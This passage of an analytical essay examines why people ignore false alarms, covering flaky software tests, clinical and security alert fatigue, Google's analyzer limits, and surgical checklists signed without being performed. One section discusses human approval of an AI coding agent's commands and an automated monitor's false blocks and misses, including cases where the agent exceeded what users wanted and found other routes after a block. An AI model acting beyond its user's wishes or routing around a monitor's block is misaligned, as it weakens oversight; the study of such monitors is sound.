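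These numbers depend on what counts as a fault. Haben and colleagues relied on Chromium's rule without checking whether the code was actually wrong, so some of their "faults" may be false alarms that lasted through six runs. In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, Ge and Zhang (2026) inspected 50 automated jobs that had failed all ten of their reruns and found that 4 were flaky, which gives some idea of how often this happens. Chromium's rule also mislabels some real faults, because it counts an intermittent fault as flaky if the test passes once.

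The 76.2 percent is also a share of failures, although the paper sometimes calls it a share of faults. A single fault can make many tests fail, and one build had 579 tests that failed every run. If a predictor dismisses most of those failures but leaves a few, developers will still see that something is wrong. The share of faults that would be missed entirely is therefore probably lower than 76.2 percent, though the study does not report it.

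### What developers say they do

In the survey by Parry and colleagues, respondents who met flaky tests at least monthly agreed more strongly than the others that flaky tests make them more likely to ignore failures that might be genuine. They averaged 2.32 on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), compared with 1.96 for the others. They also said they more often took no action about a flaky test (1.40 against 0.91, where 3 means "often") and less often tried to repair it (2.23 against 2.64).

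This could mean that frequent false alarms teach people to ignore tests, or that teams which neglect flaky tests end up with more of them. Respondents came through social media and a regional business forum, and people with strong feelings about flaky tests were probably more likely to reply. Even so, these developers had not simply given up, since the most common response in both groups, apart from rerunning the test, was to try to fix it.

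Gruber and Fraser asked respondents how often they reran tests, on a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always). The 102 respondents from the car maker BMW averaged 2.54 for rerunning failures without analysing them and 1.54 for rerunning passes because they suspected a hidden bug. They evidently doubted failures much more than passes. Among the 233 respondents recruited worldwide through a survey service, the averages were 1.89 and 2.00, and the difference was not statistically significant. One possible reason the groups differed is that nearly all the BMW respondents used continuous integration, compared with a third of the others, and so met flaky failures more often. Three-quarters of the BMW group said flaky tests very often or always made it harder to merge their changes, which gives them a strong motive to get rid of the failure.

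Five of the 14 practitioners interviewed by Habchi and colleagues ignored flaky tests that were rare or caused little trouble. One worked at a company that gives each test a flakiness score based on its past results, and said that when the score was 90 percent "you can just go on with your day". The Chromium results suggest that this is a mistake, since a test that is usually flaky may be failing today because of a fault. Another interviewee had seen colleagues ignore a result as "just a flake" when it was "an actual problem in a product".

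### What developers actually do

Build records don't rely on self-reporting, although they don't show why developers acted as they did. Ge and Zhang collected 4.9 million GitHub Actions builds from 1,960 Java projects between September 2023 and August 2024. They removed reruns that GitHub had triggered when a maintainer approved a newcomer's change, which left 52,610 builds that developers had chosen to rerun, about 1 percent of the total. Of these, 35,634 (67.7 percent) had a different outcome when rerun on the same code.

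When developers on GitHub suspected that a result was unreliable, they were right about two times in three. They chose which builds to rerun, so this rate can't be applied to all failures. Flaky tests caused 65 percent of the unstable failures and network trouble caused 15.8 percent, while some had administrative causes, such as a label missing from the proposed change. One rerun was not enough to change the result for 10,406 builds, which supports the earlier suspicion that false failures often last for a while.

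Developers at OpenStack, a large family of open-source projects for running cloud services, repeat a build by commenting "recheck". Under the official guidelines, they should examine the failure first and not recheck just to see what happens ("please DO NOT DO THAT"). In *Repeated Builds During Code Review*, Maipradit, Wang and colleagues examined ten years of reviews from four OpenStack projects. Developers rechecked at least once in 55 percent of the reviews with a failed build. They rechecked 36,783 versions of their changes after a failure, and 42 percent of these eventually passed, including 24 percent that passed after a single recheck.

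*Rechecking Recheck Requests in Continuous Integration*, a later study by Brus, Maipradit and colleagues, covered 2,285 OpenStack projects and counted each recheck separately. Of 353,700 rechecks after a failure, 32.6 percent succeeded. This is lower than the earlier study's 42 percent partly because a version that passes on its third recheck counts as one success in that study, but as two failures and a success in this one. Neither percentage is directly comparable with the 67.7 percent from GitHub, which counts whole builds and includes any change of outcome.

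OpenStack developers' accounts suggest that they know the rule but break it. Maipradit and colleagues invited 936 people who had used the recheck command to take a survey, and 24 replied. Only five had not known about the guidelines, yet 14 said they rechecked half or more of their failures. Only six reported any oversight of rechecks. However, Brus and colleagues report that 20 of the same 24 people said they still investigated failures by hand after requesting a recheck.

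A recheck is a safety risk mainly when it passes, because the change can then go ahead even if it contains an intermittent fault. If the recheck fails again, the change remains blocked and the main loss is time. None of these three studies examined whether the changes that passed on a rerun contained such a fault. The build records therefore show that developers often get past a failure without changing anything, but not how often they should have stopped.

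### Is ignoring flaky failures rational?

There is a good case that ignoring failures is often reasonable. In the worked example, eight in nine failed builds are false alarms, and at Chromium the share of flaky failures was far higher. Gruber and Fraser cite earlier research in which about 90 percent of flakiness came from the test code rather than the product. Investigating flaky failures is also expensive. In *Cross-Project Flakiness*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that it cost Microsoft about 7.2 million dollars for a single product.

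Whether to investigate a failure depends on how likely a fault is and how much missing it would cost. If an investigation costs *c*, a missed fault costs *L* and the positive predictive value is *v*, investigating is worthwhile when *v* × *L* is greater than *c*. When *v* is 11 percent, a missed fault has to cost more than about nine times as much as the investigation. A misaligned button on the shop's website may not cost that much. A fault that pays customers twice almost certainly does, so the payment team should investigate a failed refund test even if most of its failures are false. Under a general policy of ignoring flaky tests, both failures would be ignored.

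Developers can also rerun the test once and read the error if it fails again, which takes less effort than a full investigation. In the worked example, a second failure would almost always mean a real fault. So the defence applies much better to a single rerun than to the long series of rechecks that some OpenStack developers request. A single rerun still misses an intermittent fault if the test passes the second time, and a team can only catch that by recording which tests both fail and pass on the same code.

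Some evidence suggests that ignoring failures does harm. Rahman and Rigby, whose study both surveys cite, found that versions of Firefox built with failing flaky tests drew more crash reports than average. The correlation may not be causal, because a hurried or complicated version might well have both more flaky tests and more bugs. Four respondents to Gruber and Fraser's survey also named, unprompted, failures in live products as a consequence of flakiness.

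The larger problem with the defence is that it treats the rate of false alarms as fixed. A single developer with a failed build can't change that rate, so rerunning the build is sensible. But if everyone just reruns the build, nobody repairs the test and the rate stays high. Three of the practitioners Habchi and colleagues interviewed said developers were more willing to add or accept flaky tests in a suite that already had many.

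Shared tests make this harder to correct. Xiao and colleagues found that unreliable tests or jobs shared between projects affected 55 percent of the OpenStack projects that used its main testing system. The most frequent source, a data storage test, caused 201 flaky failures across 16 projects, and developers suspected a change in external software. A developer whose build fails because of such a test may be unable to fix the test. In the survey by Maipradit and colleagues, some respondents doubted that reporting the problem would help, and one said that any response would usually take days or weeks, so a developer with a release due that afternoon will type "recheck" to rerun the tests instead.

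### Remedies and their results

The best published result comes from Apple, where Kowalczyk and colleagues scored each test by how often its result flipped between passing and failing, then ranked the tests so that teams could see the worst. According to a summary by Haben and colleagues, flakiness fell by 44 percent and the tests lost less than 1 percent of their ability to detect faults. The same reduction would not be enough for the payment team, which needs something closer to the tenfold cut. If its rate of false failures fell by 44 percent, 24 percent of its sound builds would still fail, and the share of failures that signal a fault would rise only from about 11 to about 16 percent.

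Teams can also quarantine a flaky test, so that it still runs but can no longer block a build. Four of the 14 practitioners in the interviews did this, and it was the least common response in the survey by Parry and colleagues. Quarantine removes the false alarms immediately, but the team also loses whatever protection the test gave. At Chromium, where so many blocked builds depended on tests that had been flaky at some time, quarantining every such test would have been reckless. Quarantining only the worst ones would sacrifice less protection. Parry and colleagues repeat the software writer Martin Fowler's warning that a team that forgets its quarantined tests might as well have deleted them. The warning is plausible, because the developers in Kim and colleagues' sample rarely switched flaky tests back on.

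Microsoft has a system that partly prevents flaky tests from being forgotten. As Lam and colleagues describe it, the system retries a failed test once. If the test passes on the retry, the build continues, and the system files a bug report and suppresses further failures of that test for 30 days by default. The time limit is meant to keep developers from relying on suppression permanently. In six projects, the system suppressed more than 218,000 flaky failures between May and August 2019. It had identified 2,089 flaky tests over the projects' history, of which 1,040 counted as fixed, including tests that developers had deleted.

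Lam and colleagues examined five tests that were flaky because they did not wait properly for a response. For some of them, developers had lengthened a waiting time and reported the problem as fixed, but when the researchers ran the tests repeatedly, the change had no effect on how often they failed. Five tests are too few to estimate how common this mistake is, but it is easy to make. A test that fails on average once in 2,000 runs will pass 100 times in a row about 95 percent of the time, even if nobody has repaired it. A developer would have to run it about 6,000 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure if the repair did not work. One of the practitioners in the interviews recommended 1,000 runs before adding a new test. That is far more than most teams would do, and a test with this failure rate would still pass all 1,000 about 61 percent of the time.

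Technical measures also depend on someone having the time and a reason to make repairs. Andreyev (2025), in *The Art of Managing Flaky Tests at Scale*, describes a year-long programme at a large engineering organization that offered incentives for stabilizing tests, changed its charts to show which tests mattered most, and adjusted the number of failures needed to trigger an alert because people were tiring of alerts. Andreyev concludes that technical gains have to be balanced against how the organization works, but the talk's abstract gives no figures for how far flakiness fell. Raising the alert threshold has the same drawback as rerunning tests, since an intermittent fault can go unreported for longer. Rewarding developers for closing bug reports is also risky, because they can close a report by lengthening a test's waiting time even if that fixes nothing. The organization would have to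 rerun the test enough times to confirm the repair before rewarding the developer.

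## Alarms that people stop answering

A developer who doubts a failed test can rerun it in a few minutes, but a nurse who doubts a heart monitor alarm has to walk to the bed, and a security analyst has to search through records by hand to check an intruder warning. People who receive many such alarms often stop answering some of them, which researchers call alert fatigue.

### Two explanations of alert fatigue

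There are two main explanations for why people stop answering alarms. One is desensitization, in which people learn from repeated false alarms to discount the next one. The other is overload, in which more alarms arrive than anyone can answer.

Suppose the online shop's payment system raises an alarm whenever a refund looks suspicious. An employee needs 10 minutes to check each alarm, and missing a real fault does as much harm as losing 500 minutes of work. Checking is worthwhile whenever more than 10/500, or 2 percent, of alarms are real. If 5 percent are real, each 10-minute check prevents an average loss of 25 minutes. But checking 200 alarms would take 2,000 minutes and a shift lasts 480, so the employee can check only 48. If the employee can't tell beforehand which alarms are real, they will find two or three of the ten real faults, even though the other 152 alarms were also worth checking.

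Overload and desensitization predict the most different behavior on a quiet day. If only 20 alarms arrive and one is real, an overloaded employee will check them all, while a desensitized one will still ignore most of them. If 200 alarms arrive and 150 are real, the employee has good reason to trust them but has time to answer only a quarter. Hiring four more people would solve the overload without making anyone trust the alarms more. Removing false alarms should help in both cases.

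### Laboratory experiments on alarm reliability

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered roughly a quarter. The other 10 percent answered all of the alarms or none.

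Matching is a poor way to find faults. If people can't tell which alarms are real, answering a quarter of them finds only a quarter of the real faults. An employee who matched the 5 percent reliability of the refund alarms would check 10 of the 200, find half a fault on average and have 380 minutes to spare. This example goes beyond what the experiment tested, since none of its alarms were that unreliable. The students also had another task to do, so ignoring some alarms may have been sensible.

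Other researchers have asked how unreliable a warning system can be before people do better without it. The best-known estimate comes from Wickens and Dixon, who in 2007 combined 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of people with an imperfect aid and people with none. They scored each comparison from −2 (the aid clearly hurt) to 2 (it clearly helped) and fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero, where the aid neither helped nor hurt, at 70 percent reliability, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

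"Reliability" here means the share of all events that the aid classifies correctly, including those where it correctly raises no alarm. Suppose 20 of 1,000 refunds are faulty, and the aid flags all 20 along with 80 sound ones. It has classified 920 refunds correctly, so its reliability is 92 percent, although only 20 percent of its alarms are real. An aid can therefore meet the 70 percent threshold even when far fewer than 70 percent of its alarms are real.

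The threshold is also less certain than it looks. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Separation Management* (2012) for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether software that predicts when aircraft will come too close would help air traffic controllers. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect, not just whether it was statistically significant. They estimated the threshold at 65 percent, with an interval from 39 to 72 percent.

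In the analysis, an aid's usefulness was not dependably linked to its positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are real. In one visual search experiment, only 23 percent of the alarms were real, and people still did much better with the aid. In a flight experiment, 56 percent were real, and people did much worse with it. All nine negative results came from two studies by the same research group, both of which measured a secondary task during flight. Without those two studies, no threshold could be estimated. An alarm's value may depend as much on the recipient's other tasks as on how often the alarm is right.

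### Alerts that doctors override

Many hospital computer systems warn doctors when a drug they prescribe could cause an allergic reaction or interact with the patient's other drugs. Doctors can accept or override the warning. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of such alerts. They then tested two possible explanations, heavy or complex workloads and repeated alerts, on the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners around New York, who had received about 1.3 million reminders (to offer a flu vaccine, for instance) and 326,000 drug alerts.

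Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8 percent of them, compared with 26.7 percent for those below the median. After adjustment for other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30 percent lower acceptance rate. The rate was also 10 percent lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no difference.

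Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitization by following six new reminders over time. Only the flu reminder showed an early peak and then a drop, probably because many patients seen later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. The researchers conclude that their evidence favours overload.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The researchers count repeated alerts as a cause of overload because dismissing them takes effort. But a repeat is also much like a false alarm, so clinicians who had learned to distrust reminders would produce the same result. The link may also run partly the other way, if reminders come back because clinicians ignored them the first time. The researchers measured workload by the number of visits in a year, which mostly separates people who worked more at the clinics from people who worked less. They had no data on time pressure, so they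 couldn't tell whether a clinician was rushed on a particular afternoon. The six new reminders also went to people who were already receiving thousands a year and may have been desensitized before the study began.

Two other studies they cite help separate the explanations. In a randomized trial of public health messages, the odds that recipients remembered a message's content fell by 41 percent for each extra message per week, which suggests that quantity alone does harm. In a trial of alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for research, the response rate fell from about 50 to about 35 percent over 36 weeks, as desensitization predicts. Both mechanisms probably contribute, in proportions that vary with the alert.

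#### When an override is the right decision

A high override rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since a doctor may know that a patient has taken two drugs together safely for years. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2 percent of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient (33 percent) or adjust the dose (27.1 percent) as recommended. If they did, about 60 percent of the overrides followed the warning's advice. But doctors entered these reasons in order to proceed, and a hurried doctor might pick any reason that clears the alert.

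An expert has to review the patient's chart to judge whether an override was appropriate, which was impossible for the roughly one million alerts in the New York study. Ancker and colleagues describe a smaller study that did review charts, and the only factor it linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of unimportant alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence of harm than any override rate, because it concerns warnings that the doctor should have heeded.

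It is also unclear how much patients are harmed when doctors ignore these alerts. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* reviews studies from 1990 through 2024 and starts from the premise that nobody has proved the alerts improve patients' health.

Override rates can also mislead after a clean-up. After one children's hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent. That could happen without any pharmacist paying more attention. Suppose they override 93 of 100 alerts, and the hospital then removes 50 that they always overrode. They now override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86 percent. The clean-up would still have spared them 50 interruptions.

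### Quieter wards

Intensive care monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, blood pressure or oxygen level crosses a limit. Staff can reduce alarms by setting the limits to suit each patient. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports on a programme that trained nurses to manage alarms. Observers recorded 694 alarms before the training and 522 afterwards, and the share that were false fell from 79.5 to 48.9 percent.

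By those percentages, false alarms fell from about 552 to 255, while true alarms rose from about 141 to 262. Better-adjusted monitors explain the drop in false alarms more easily than the rise in true ones. The patients may have been sicker in the second period, or the observers may have classified alarms differently, and either would make the training look more effective than it was.

Fewer alarms may not be enough to relieve the staff, because nurses who have learned to distrust alarms have little reason to trust the ones that remain. In a transplant and cardiac unit, recorded alarms fell 24 percent, from 64,500 to 49,319, after a change to the monitors' default settings. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports the project's conclusion in its title, although only 24 nurses completed both surveys.

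Reducing alarms also risks losing real ones, so a hospital needs to measure whether patients are worse off as a result. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021) aimed to halve the oxygen alarms that stopped on their own, from 14 to 7 per patient-hour. They changed the limits, delayed the alarms slightly and tried a new sensor. Throughout, they tracked how much time the newborns spent in the target oxygen range, so they would have noticed if fewer alarms meant worse care. A software team that quarantines flaky tests could similarly track how many faults reach customers.

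Without such measures, staff may start disabling or ignoring alarms on their own. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies and describes wards that deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because earlier ones had exhausted the nurses. Surveys of alert fatigue can miss staff who have given up on alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant reported no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that staff no longer relied on them.

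### Security alarms

In 2013, attackers broke into the US retailer Target and installed software to steal customers' card details. A new $1.6 million detection system raised an alarm, and security staff in Bangalore passed it to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic suggest in *99% False Positives* (2022) that Target's staff may have distrusted the warning. The system could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common because false alarms make teams reluctant to let software act alone.

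The paper's title comes from one analyst's estimate, not a measurement. The researchers surveyed 20 security workers and interviewed 21, and because the survey was anonymous, some people may have done both. In the survey, one participant reported finding a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200. By the refund example's 2 percent rule, the first person's alerts would not be worth checking. But a missed intrusion can take far more than 500 minutes to deal with, and then checking is worthwhile even if only one alert in 100 is real.

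The interviews also showed that "false positive" covers two different things. Sometimes the tool is wrong, as when one customer sold furniture called a drop table and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. More often, according to one interviewee, the tool correctly reports something the organization has decided to tolerate. Many companies, for example, run outdated versions of the programming language Java, and their tools keep reporting it. Analysts call such an alarm a benign trigger. A more accurate detector would not get rid of it. The company has to update Java or tell the tool which machines to leave out, and the second option leaves the weakness in place while removing the reminder.

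Managers at some centres judge analysts by how many alarms they close, which can make matters worse by rewarding quick dismissals, much as a release deadline rewards a quick rerun. Analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks said they feel the opposite pressure and report almost anything suspicious, because they fear fines or looking incompetent. This passes the overload on to the customer.

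Newer evidence suggests that analysts often judge alarms correctly but can't say why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed real alarms from a working security centre to 12 of its employees. The employees were right in 83 percent of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. The sample is small, and, as with the predictor of flaky tests at Chromium, the 83 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the alarms were false. The missing justifications are still a practical problem, because a supervisor can't tell whether an analyst dismissed an alarm based on expertise or by reflex because they were tired.

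### Google's limit on unhelpful warnings

Software teams face the same problem with static analysis, in which a program reads code without running it and warns of likely faults. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes the company's early failures with the tool FindBugs. Google first listed the tool's warnings on a web page that few engineers visited. Then, in May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640. Many of the bugs were real but too unimportant to fix.

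Google later set limits on "effective false positives," its term for warnings after which the developer takes no positive action. Checks that stop code from compiling must produce none, and checks that comment during code review, when a colleague reads a proposed change, must keep them under 10 percent. Each comment has a "Please fix" and a "Not useful" button, and if an analyzer's ratio of "Not useful" clicks exceeds 10 percent, the team responsible disables it until its authors improve it. In January 2018, developers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day and "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day.

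This limit is far stricter than the rule in the refund example, where an alarm was worth checking if it had more than a 2 percent chance of being real. It makes sense if false warnings make people distrust real ones. Suppose two analyzers each give 100 warnings, of which 95 are real for the first and 30 for the second. Suppose also that developers, like the students in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, match their response rate to the share of real warnings.

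| Situation | Real faults acted on |
|---|---|
| Both analyzers run, and developers trust them equally | 78 |
| Google disables the weaker analyzer | 90 |
| Both run, and developers judge each on its own record | 99 |

Disabling the weaker analyzer discards 30 real warnings and still gets more faults fixed, but only if developers treat both analyzers alike. If they can tell the two apart, the 10 percent limit leaves faults unfixed with no benefit. Sadowski and colleagues report that false positives made developers lose confidence in FindBugs as a whole, which supports the limit, but they did not measure how far distrust of one analyzer spreads to others. They say in a footnote that the first author chose 10 percent "somewhat arbitrarily", though it has since seemed to suit developers and matches the limit at other companies.

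The limit can suppress real faults. A correct warning counts as false if the developer misunderstands it. About once a week, somebody complained about a check on text-formatting commands, and the check was right every time. The team reworded the message and the complaints stopped, but a less patient team might have switched the check off. Clicks also don't measure severity, so an analyzer that finds rare but disastrous payment errors faces the same limit as one that finds untidy code. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler criteria exclude many serious problems. Google partly makes up for this by showing some of these problems during review and letting individual projects turn on about 70 optional analyses, some of which would annoy other teams. A payment team, for example, could accept a noisy check on refunds without imposing it on the whole company.

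### People who approve an AI agent's actions

Permission requests from AI coding agents are a new kind of alarm for many developers. Claude Code, made by the AI developer Anthropic, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command that could change or delete something. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. As with doctors' overrides, the rate alone is little evidence that users have stopped checking, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. Users reject 39 percent of the whole plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything they see, though plans may be wrong more often than single commands.

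To find out whether people were checking permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. An automated check, in which another AI model reviews each command, blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89 percent). The testers blocked 6 that the automated check let through.

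The testers also got worse with practice, blocking about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This looks more like desensitization than overload, since the requests came one at a time, though boredom or tiredness could produce the same decline. Desensitization would explain only part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have cared less about the damage because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was testing a feature that it wanted to make the default. Even so, the results offer little evidence that routine human approval is an effective safeguard.

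Many users had already turned off some or all permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them all, and 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude not to ask again about commands.

Replacing the human with an automated check doesn't remove the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for an earlier version of its check, which works in two stages. A quick filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower review then clears most of those flags.

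| Version of the check | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter followed by slower review | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts false blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. The figures for misses are rough because they come from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because people who are interrupted too often turn the protection off, which is much the same reason that Google disables noisy analyzers. A false block is also less disruptive here than a false alarm in a hospital, because Claude usually finds another way to do the task without asking anyone.

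The check returns control to the user after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so the user sees fewer requests and has more reason to take each one seriously. Anthropic's experiment did not test whether people then catch more than 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. The company still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

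## Checklists that are signed but not carried out

A failed build or an alarm appears whether or not anyone wants it, but a checklist only works if people carry it out, and those same people usually fill in the record. Suppose the payment team's release checklist includes the item "refund limit tested". The test takes twenty minutes, but someone could tick the box in a second without running it, and the record would look the same.

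### What a checklist is supposed to do

Checklists in surgery and aviation mostly list things that skilled people already know how to do. They serve partly as a memory aid, because even experts forget routine steps. They also force a pause and give junior staff a set moment to raise a concern.

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points. At the "sign-in", before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies. At the "time-out", before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each say what might go wrong. At the "sign-out", before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no sponge or needle is missing, and the team discusses the patient's recovery. Airline crews follow a similar routine, in which one pilot reads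 out an item, the crew verifies it and the other pilot answers.

A checklist can lose some of these functions and keep others. If a nurse silently checks that the patient has had antibiotics and then ticks the box, the list still works as a memory aid, but nobody else has paused or heard the answer. If the nurse ticks all the boxes out of habit, the list serves only as a record.

### The study that made the checklist famous

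Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the WHO checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent.

The study had no control group because the researchers thought that if they randomly assigned the checklist to some operating rooms, its use would spread to the others. They kept the study under a year so that long-term improvements in surgery were unlikely to explain the result. Staff might also have worked more carefully because they knew about the study. The results were much the same with and without an observer in the room, but unobserved staff still knew that their hospital was taking part.

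Along with the checklist, each hospital had a local project leader, management support, training, and information about its own weak points. Three of the hospitals changed where patients received antibiotics.

Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, including antibiotics at the right time and a sponge count. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2 to 56.7 percent. But patients did not always do better at the hospitals where use of the steps increased most.

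| Hospital | Patients given all six steps, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 94.1% → 94.2% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| Site 4 | 67.1% → 63.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% |
| Site 5 | 0% → 0% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| Site 7 | 46.7% → 92.1% | 12.4% → 8.0% |

At Site 5, correct use of antibiotics rose from 29.8 to 96.2 percent, which seems to explain why wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. The improvement at Site 1 is harder to explain, because staff were already carrying out the six steps almost perfectly. The briefings may have helped, but the researchers couldn't measure how often teams held them. Something other than the checklist may also have changed.

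### No clear benefit in Ontario

In 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after adoption, using administrative health data on more than 215,000 procedures. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations.

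The three main possible explanations are that the checklist does little in ordinary hospitals, that the staff did not carry it out, and that the study was too short or too weak to detect a benefit.

The last explanation is only partly convincing. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20 percent lower to 3 percent higher, which rules out anything like the halving in the original study but is consistent with a modest benefit. If the observed fall of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate was real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 procedures after adoption, enough to easily justify a checklist that takes a few minutes. For complications, the interval ran from 10 percent lower odds to 3 percent higher, so a large benefit is unlikely. Three months may be too short for a team to change its habits, but Haynes and colleagues began collecting data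 in the first week of use and aimed to finish each phase within three months.

The patient safety researcher Lucian Leape argued in an accompanying editorial, *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), that Ontario's staff had probably not used the checklist. He could not show this directly because nobody had watched the operations. Studies elsewhere have since made it easier to judge how reliable a hospital's own figures are.

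### What the cameras recorded

The best recent comparison comes from a Copenhagen hospital, where an "OR Black Box" in one operating room records video, sound and equipment data. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compares recordings of 45 gynaecological operations from 2021 with the patients' electronic records. The hospital's version of the checklist has 28 items, which a nurse ticks off on a screen.

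| Phase | Items ticked in the records | Items completed on video |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 80% | 40% |
| Time-out | 95% | 47% |
| Sign-out | 92% | 57% |
| Whole checklist | 89% | 47% |

The video figure for the sign-out appears to leave out nine operations in which the team held no sign-out. Counting those as zero lowers the figure to about 46 percent.

Møller and colleagues counted an item as completed only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. A nurse who silently checked that the oxygen sensor was working could honestly tick the box, but the item would not count as completed on video. The gap therefore means that teams often went without the shared pause and discussion, not that staff skipped half of the safety checks. On average, about a quarter of the people in the room were busy with something else during the checklist, and half of the eight-item time-outs took 42 seconds or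 less. Everyone had consented to the recording, so ordinary practice may well be worse.

In 31 of the operations, staff ticked nearly every sign-in item. In the other 14, they left the same five items blank every time, including the risk of heavy bleeding and the need for antibiotics. If staff had actually skipped these checks, the blanks would probably vary more from one operation to the next. The pattern looks more like two habits of filling in the form, perhaps because in some operations nobody entered the items that belonged to the anaesthesia team.

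How a hospital phrases its question also matters. Every team in Copenhagen held a sign-in, so a manager who asked whether the sign-in had taken place would get a truthful answer of 100 percent. For the same 45 operations, the records would give 80 percent and the video 40. A health ministry that collects the first figure learns very little about what the video would show. Similarly, a reader of an AI developer's system card, which reports the developer's own tests, does not see how carefully anyone carried them out.

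Other hospitals have found similar gaps with less equipment. Hospitals in Colorado reported that checklists were standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested otherwise. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) therefore had trained staff at ten hospitals observe 854 operations, and reported the results in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*. They found that compliance fell short. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports that UK hospital audits showed high compliance, while direct observation suggested less.

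Sometimes the problem is visible from the forms alone. In *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of gynaecological surgery, the form was in the patient's chart in 93 percent of cases, but staff had ticked every item in only 22 percent. Forms were missing more often at night, possibly because of thinner staffing or more urgent cases, but the night forms that were present were no less complete. A manager who sees a half-empty form knows that something is missing, but can't tell from a fully ticked form that nobody read it out.

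### Does better execution save lives?

These studies make Leape's explanation plausible, but the gap it must explain is large. Complications fell by 36 percent in the original study, while Ontario's data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 10 percent. If poor execution was the only difference, Ontario's hospitals got less than about 28 percent of the benefit seen in the pilot hospitals, where 43 percent of patients still missed at least one of the six steps. It seems more likely that execution was poor and the original estimate was also too high, or at least too high for hospitals that were already fairly safe. In the original study's high-income hospitals, deaths fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could be chance.

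*Comparing compliance* summarizes a study by van Klei and colleagues that looked at execution directly. The odds of death were 56 percent lower when staff had completed the checklist, but when they had left it incomplete, the odds were no lower than without one. This could be because execution matters, but the same pattern could appear even if the checklist did nothing, because a patient who arrives bleeding heavily is more likely both to die and to have an incomplete form.

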